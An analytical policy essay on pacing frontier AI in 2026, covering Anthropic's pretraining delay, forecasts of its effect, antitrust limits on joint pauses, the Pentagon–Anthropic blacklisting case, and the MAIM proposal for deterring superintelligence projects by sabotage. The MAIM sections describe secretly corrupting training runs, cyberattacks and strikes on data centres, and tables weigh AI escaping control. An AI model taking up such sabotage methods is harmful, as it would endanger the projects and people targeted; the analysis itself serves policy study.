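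On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI stayed near the front despite giving up that release. About seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of models, ranked second in the world (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

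In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January. The delay did not follow a particular incident. Amodei wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable.

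Besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

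There is little sign that either company was copying the other. OpenAI's pauses followed its own incidents, and Anthropic's delay came three months after the first of them. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would slow down. No rival seems to have announced a matching delay by early December, but that was only a few days later, and a rival could be slowing down without saying so.

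Outsiders also can't easily check a company's reasons for pausing. Liu quotes some online commenters who called the August pause marketing, and one who suspected that safety might become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. An independent evaluator working inside the company could probably tell whether safety was the real reason, and Anthropic has begun to let such evaluators in.

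### How much time did Anthropic's delay buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low mainly because the delay doesn't stop research. Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep testing ideas through November and December, and the company can apply the results to the model it starts training in January. It loses only six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that model would have made research 6% faster than the current one does, getting it 42 days late would set research back by 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days. The 6% is invented, and the forecasters' model is much more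 elaborate, but the example shows how a delay of weeks can set research back by only days.

The result depends on the assumption that AI gets dangerous mainly by speeding up AI research. If dangerous abilities came mostly from the next big pretraining run, Anthropic's delay could postpone them by close to six weeks, or not at all if a rival would have reached them first anyway.

The 14-day wait sounds smaller but could matter more, because it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that its effect is still limited, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The table also includes the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require, and a cap, from Larsen and Dean (2026) in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the share of computing power that companies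 may spend on capabilities research.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
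| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion" | About 1 year |

All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or from others using its model, so they don't confirm one another. They are also very uncertain. People who see AI as a normal technology doubt the model's assumption that AI research can speed itself up dramatically.

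Even so, the ranking of the measures is informative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two" for work on alignment. Of the measures, only the cap comes close to that, because it cuts the number of experiments from the first day. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company moves much of its computing power from research to serving customers, so it might earn more in the short run. But if it did this alone, its product would soon be outdated.

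In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. If six more generations of Claude separate us from a dangerous system, as he supposes, a 14-day wait for each adds up to only 84 days.

### Could a small step still set a precedent?

Amodei rests his case on a "race to the top" rather than on the days gained. In this race, a responsible company gives its rivals reasons to copy it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

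That claim comes from someone with a strong interest in believing it, but it has some independent support. Anthropic published a framework for handling dangerous capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were also asking for such documents, so imitation was probably only part of the cause. A lab also gives up much less by writing a framework than by stopping a training run. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months, and none did.

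A voluntary delay may influence governments more than rivals. Legislators considering a 60-day wait can look at how the 14-day version went. A company that gives up something valuable also makes its warnings more believable. But investors did not treat Anthropic's announcement as much of a sacrifice. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Other news may have moved the price, and the company had just raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, so it could afford to wait.

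Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Amodei admits this tension, since being ahead gives a company more influence but also speeds up the field. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the quality of the safety practices that rivals copy, and Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's are woefully inadequate.

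Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 without a slowdown, so avoiding catastrophe might require a pause within six to twelve months. He therefore recommends pressing companies to slow down without waiting for the federal government, as well as lobbying California. If his dates are right, voluntary restraint may be the only kind available in time, though companies have so far offered far less of it than he wants.

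### Would a joint pause be legal?

Firms could avoid falling behind one another by pausing together. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a way to do it:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the danger and put safeguards in place.
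5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

American competition law may forbid competing firms from agreeing to slow down. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification, and a joint pause is an agreement not to develop or release products.

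The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. A company that pauses on its own makes no agreement, so it faces little risk. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, though one firm's failed test would still halt another's work. A formal pact is the riskiest option, and the promises, checks and penalties that would make it work would also help a plaintiff prove that it exists.

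Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves, claiming that such bidding would endanger the public. A court might treat the risk of catastrophe differently, but a company that lost could owe three times the damage it caused. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

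The government could remove much of this risk in several ways. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which opened an inquiry in February 2026 into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, could promise to judge safety agreements under the rule of reason. Congress could create a narrow antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives companies a defence if they join a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. Officials used this provision during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies, but it might be difficult to apply it to an agreement to produce less.

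Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he considers it the least likely in the near term. Exemptions carry a risk because companies could use a safety pact to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted the United States to be a giant in AI without unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

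Competition law is a good reason for firms not to sign a secret or informal pact. It doesn't explain why a firm would decline to pause on its own, or why it would oppose a law that would bind it and its rivals equally.

### Are the companies asking for rules or shaping them?

Amodei's November essay asks Congress for five things: risk assessments, mandatory testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a waiting period before new models help build their successors, and a power to block training or release when safety has not kept up. Companies also lobby against particular bills. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and allowed the state to sue them. OpenAI opposed it. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* reports that Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote that its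 benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though Anthropic said it was not certain. The governor vetoed the bill.

The companies and their investors fund opposing sides in elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Companies are also writing standards for themselves under the White House Accord.

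Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that rules come to serve the industry instead of the public. An industry might get rules too weak to matter, or rules so expensive that only the largest firms can follow them. Amodei replies that Anthropic has advocated regulation even when people accused it of capture. He also opposes a broad federal override of state laws and says that following a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking capture would probably want both the override and the protection.

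But self-interest could also lead Anthropic to support a slowdown. Artificial Analysis ranked its best model first in November, and a law that slowed everyone equally would help preserve that lead. The export controls that Amodei supports directly burden his Chinese competitors. Better evidence would come from cases in which sincere concern and self-interest favor different actions.

| Evidence | Suggests capture | Suggests sincere concern |
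|---|---|---|
| A strict bill is close to passing | The company praises regulation but asks for weaker wording | It supports the bill, penalties included |
| Private lobbying | Contradicts what executives say in public | Matches it |
| Who bears the cost | Mainly smaller or foreign competitors | Mainly the company itself |
| The company falls behind | It drops its voluntary limits | It keeps them |

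On the first test, OpenAI's record on SB 1047 looks bad and Anthropic's looks mixed, although a company can sincerely think a bill is badly written. Anthropic did better in 2025, when it endorsed California's law on frontier models before it passed, but that law was much milder. The last test hasn't happened yet, because Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait while it was ahead.

Sincere companies can still mislead a government. Their staff know their methods best, so they may recommend tests that those methods happen to pass, and Congress has few experts who would notice. Legislators could guard against this by hiring independent evaluators and asking companies to comment publicly on the text of a bill. Comments on a bill with a compulsory 60-day wait would be particularly revealing, since Amodei has already said he wants one.

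## Could recognising the stakes make governments more dangerous?

A government that becomes convinced of advanced AI's power might race harder, take over the companies that build it, or attack a rival's data centres. Its choice depends partly on which dangers it comes to believe in. The case for briefing officials and testing models, however, depends on governments behaving more safely once they understand the technology.

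### Dominance and loss of control

A government can believe that superintelligence would bring dominance without believing that it might escape control, or the reverse, and the two beliefs support different policies.

| | AI will probably stay under control | AI may well escape control |
|---|---|---|
| **AI won't bring dominance** | Ordinary product rules; buy whatever is useful | Safety tests and incident reports at home; share safety methods with rivals |
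| **AI will bring dominance** | Race, restrict the rival's chips, perhaps nationalise the leading laboratories | Seek verified limits; if that fails, race out of fear or sabotage the rival |

A government that expects advanced AI to give the leading country dominance, and isn't worried about losing control of the technology, has the most reason to race. A government that worries about losing control but doesn't expect the leader to dominate can help its rivals with safety, because it loses little if they get ahead and could suffer if they have an accident.

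A government is harder to predict if it fears both that a rival's AI project could succeed and that it could go out of control. Katzke and Futerman's Manhattan Trap implies that such a government should prefer mutual restraint. But each fear also gives it a reason to attack the project.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government sees a 50% chance that its rival will finish building superintelligence. It counts being dominated as a loss of 60 and a disaster as a loss of 100. If it thinks the system might escape, it puts the chance of that at 30%. Bombing the rival's data centres would halve the chance that the rival finishes, but the government counts the risk of a wider war as a loss of 16.

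| What the government believes | Expected loss if it waits | Expected loss if it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings dominance | 30 | 31 |
| AI may escape control | 15 | 23.5 |
| Both | 36 | 34 |

Neither belief alone justifies an attack, but the two together do. A reliable agreement to stop would be better than both options in every row if the government's loss from it were less than 15. A government convinced that AI could escape is therefore more eager for a deal, but may also be more likely to attack if no deal is available.

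Leaders will rarely be sure of either belief. In her volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another's abilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage, by contrast, sees speed as the danger because it makes developers cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but governments that expect the winner to dominate have strong reasons to hide their progress.

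### Would governments take over the laboratories?

A government that sees a frontier model as a decisive weapon is unlikely to leave it entirely to a private company. Under nationalisation, the state could guard the model more closely, and no American developer would lose customers to another by slowing down. But a few officials would then control the technology, outside experts would see less of it, and Beijing would have more reason to treat it as a military threat. Leicht warns in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that hasty nationalisation on security grounds could entrench concentrated power.

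An American president can't simply seize an industry. When Truman took over the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. But governments have milder ways to control a company. They can put conditions in contracts, exclude firms that refuse, or use emergency laws to compel them to supply what the government needs. The Pentagon used or threatened all of these against Anthropic in 2026.

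### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the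 restrictions. This second threat implied that the government needed Claude, even though the first would label the company that makes it a security risk. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

The Pentagon's supporters think elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to fight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system the armed forces depend on. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

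Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and it offered to help move the work to another supplier. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see how the military was using Claude.

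Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so two courts reviewed it.

| Court | Date | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in San Francisco | 27 August 2026 | For Anthropic: the government unlawfully retaliated against its speech and denied it a fair process |
| Federal appeals court in Washington | 25 September 2026 | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found little basis for the label other than the company's criticism of the government. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Just after applying the label, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract and told Anthropic the two sides were "very close".

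The majority on the Washington appeals court gave more weight to the risk of failure in battle. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

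On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

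Anthropic used the unpredictability of AI to argue against letting Claude kill without human control, while the judges who sided with the Pentagon saw it as a reason to distrust Claude. But if unpredictability were the main problem, the Pentagon should be equally wary of autonomous weapons that use any other company's model.

The Pentagon can fairly object that it is undemocratic for a company to set military policy. Congress could answer that objection by setting limits on autonomous weapons itself, so that suppliers don't have to. Punishing Anthropic may teach other developers to stay quiet. Hegseth told the company that its competitors had never raised such concerns, and Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business.

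The dispute shows that officials can value a model highly and treat its maker's safety limits as an obstacle. But it concerns only two uses of today's AI, so we can't infer from it what a government would do with superintelligence.

### How deterrence by sabotage would work

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a way to turn the fear of dominance into restraint, together with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It would work roughly like this:

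1. Each state watches the other's AI projects, at first by spying and later through agreed inspections.
2. It tells the other what would count as a bid for dominance. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.
3. It threatens to sabotage any project that crosses this line. The sabotage would start small, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres.
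4. The other state expects to lose its project before finishing it, so it has less reason to try.
5. Because both states' projects are vulnerable, both have a reason to negotiate limits and accept inspections.

Nuclear deterrence works differently, because it threatens to punish an attack after it happens. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to show why such a threat fails in a race to AGI. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of trying. Winning a prize *V* justifies the strike only if π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* is above zero, so *V* must be more than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

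If *D* is 1,000, *I* is 10 and π is 0.5, the prize must be worth more than 1,020 to justify moving first. If π falls to 0.1, it must be worth more than 9,100. Both sides wait because they can do so safely. In a race to AGI, however, a state that waits may be dominated if its rival's system works and ruined if it fails. If waiting carries an expected loss of 500, the prize needed to justify moving first at π = 0.5 falls from 1,020 to 20.

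Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics who say MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence stable. They point out that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because sabotage is supposed to stop a project before anyone can use the result. They prefer to compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That example became less reassuring five months later, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

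### Would the threats work?

Critics doubt that a state could define the line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe "salami slicing", in which a rival advances in steps each too small to justify an attack. This already looks like a problem, since AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and there is no obvious point at which such help becomes a recursion. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis adds that a recursion might happen too fast for rivals to respond. He prefers earlier, more visible limits, such as limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres.

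Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. They also think vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice a power grid failure, while a foreign government might not notice that a laboratory had stopped needing its human researchers.

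Detection is a separate difficulty, because a spy who finds a data centre still has to work out what the model inside can do, and developers themselves often can't predict that. Abecassis also sees the plan as circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a government that has promised to attack at a certain point may find it harder to wait for better evidence.

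Sabotage might also achieve too little. A developer can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved copy, or spread its computing power across many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. But Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground. They also think sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on defences, which would leave less for research and show how determined it was.

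Relying on delay means attacking repeatedly, though. Suppose each attack sets the rival back six months and has a 5% chance of starting a war. Holding the rival back for five years would take ten attacks, and the chance that at least one started a war would be about 40%.

The threat of escalation could also stop a state from attacking. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that superintelligence projects would create this tension anyway, and that talks, inspections and agreed steps of escalation would reduce it.

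Protecting AI projects can create further danger, though it seems the least provocative of the three ways to avert attacks that Karl Mueller lists in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. The others are threatening retaliation and offering rivals benefits or reassurance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, warns that if projects became resistant to sabotage, rivals would have only missile strikes left to threaten. Under MAIM, each country would therefore have to leave its most valuable AI projects somewhat exposed, which would be hard to defend to voters.

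Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as security officials grasp the stakes, until governments accept sabotage of a rival's superintelligence project as self-defence. Governments would have adapted, but the new norm would make it easier to start a war over an intelligence report. The talks and inspections are the safest parts of the plan, though Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would rush to accept inspections without pressure, and the record of arms control lends that doubt some support.

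### What can war games show?

Nobody has tried MAIM, so some researchers look for clues in role-play. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described 43 games of Intelligence Rising, run over four years. Each turn, teams playing governments and AI companies choose research and policies, and facilitators tell them the results. The facilitators saw races destabilise the game's world, and cybersecurity was often critical. Players made international agreements, but these weren't always robust, and unexpected crises could change a game's direction.

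The AI Futures Project used about 25 tabletop exercises to prepare its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Abecassis reports that in such games the American and Chinese players commonly sabotage each other's AI projects in secret. The sabotage slows both projects, but he had not seen any attack stop AI development, even unrestricted cyberattacks or physical strikes. That counts against MAIM, though he admits the sample is limited.

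The rules also influence what happens. If a facilitator decides that a cyberattack sets a laboratory back three months, the game can't show whether a real attack would set it back three days or three years. Players tend to be already interested in AI, and none of them risks losing a real election or city. Even if something never happened in 43 independent games, its true chance could be as high as 7% per game.

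Games are better at finding problems that planners have missed, such as two agencies that each expect the other to order a shutdown. They can also teach players how a crisis feels, but the lesson is only as good as the scenario. In June 2001, former officials played Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, and projected deaths reached about a million. Critics thought it greatly exaggerated how fast the disease would spread. Exercises like this still alarmed Vice President Dick Cheney, and after the 11 September attacks his fear of terrorists with biological weapons helped shape American policy.

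### Who benefits from a crisis?

The Iraq War is a reason to doubt that a serious AI accident would finally bring good policy, as some people hope. From the late 1990s, a group of American conservatives had argued for removing Saddam Hussein. But George W. Bush campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy, and no faction in his administration dominated foreign affairs before the September 11 attacks. The attacks made leaders terrified of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Although there was no good evidence that Iraq had taken part, those who already wanted to overthrow Saddam found it much easier to make their case.

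The American public had not been calling for an invasion of Iraq before the Bush administration argued for one. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and the United States invaded four months later. It found no stockpiles of the weapons it had gone to war over. American intelligence had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 war, which may have made analysts too ready to conclude that Iraq was hiding weapons.

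The Iraq war is therefore a warning about MAIM as well as about crises. A government attacked to eliminate a capability that did not exist, even though inspectors were in the country. Better inspections of data centres would help only if leaders were willing to believe reassuring results.

After an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people, different officials might propose licensing frontier models, taking over the laboratories, or striking foreign data centres. The proposal the government chose might have little to do with the cause of the attack. It would probably be one that somebody had already prepared, as were the invasion of Iraq and the law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

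But preparation isn't enough if the people who did it have no influence. The State Department had organised detailed studies of how to run Iraq after Saddam, but the officials in charge of the occupation largely ignored them. Policies adopted in a crisis can also last a long time. Congress authorised the Iraq War in October 2002 and did not repeal the authorisation until December 2025.

### Rules now or plans for later?

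People who worry about superintelligence disagree about how to prepare for such a moment. Leicht thinks the fight over superintelligence policy should wait until human-level AI is in wide use. Before then, he argues, nobody knows enough to write good rules, and politicians won't consider measures on the necessary scale. He also expects that later period to be dangerous, because job losses and international tension could lead to reckless policy.

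He would use the time to improve the conditions for a good decision. That means planning for job losses, giving more countries access to advanced AI so that fewer feel threatened enough to strike first, and building expertise in government. His argument depends on a gap, probably of years, between human-level AI and superintelligence. He accepts that it doesn't suit a rapid intelligence explosion, in which officials might have only weeks to use what they had prepared.

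The events of 2026 only partly fit his view. Senators were already proposing measures as drastic as a ban on superintelligence, though none became law. Most of that year's bills drew on older ideas, so people who wait for an opening before drafting rules may miss it.

Pressing for rules now can also help governments prepare. For example, a duty to report incidents quickly would help officials work out whether a rival, a criminal or a runaway AI system was behind an attack. That would be useful whether superintelligence was two or twenty years away.

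Emergency plans would need more detail than most current bills contain. They could specify who may order a shutdown, what evidence the president needs before blaming a foreign state, and when emergency powers expire unless Congress renews them. An expiry date would matter most for the power to take over laboratories, because officials in control of the most capable AI might be very reluctant to give it up.
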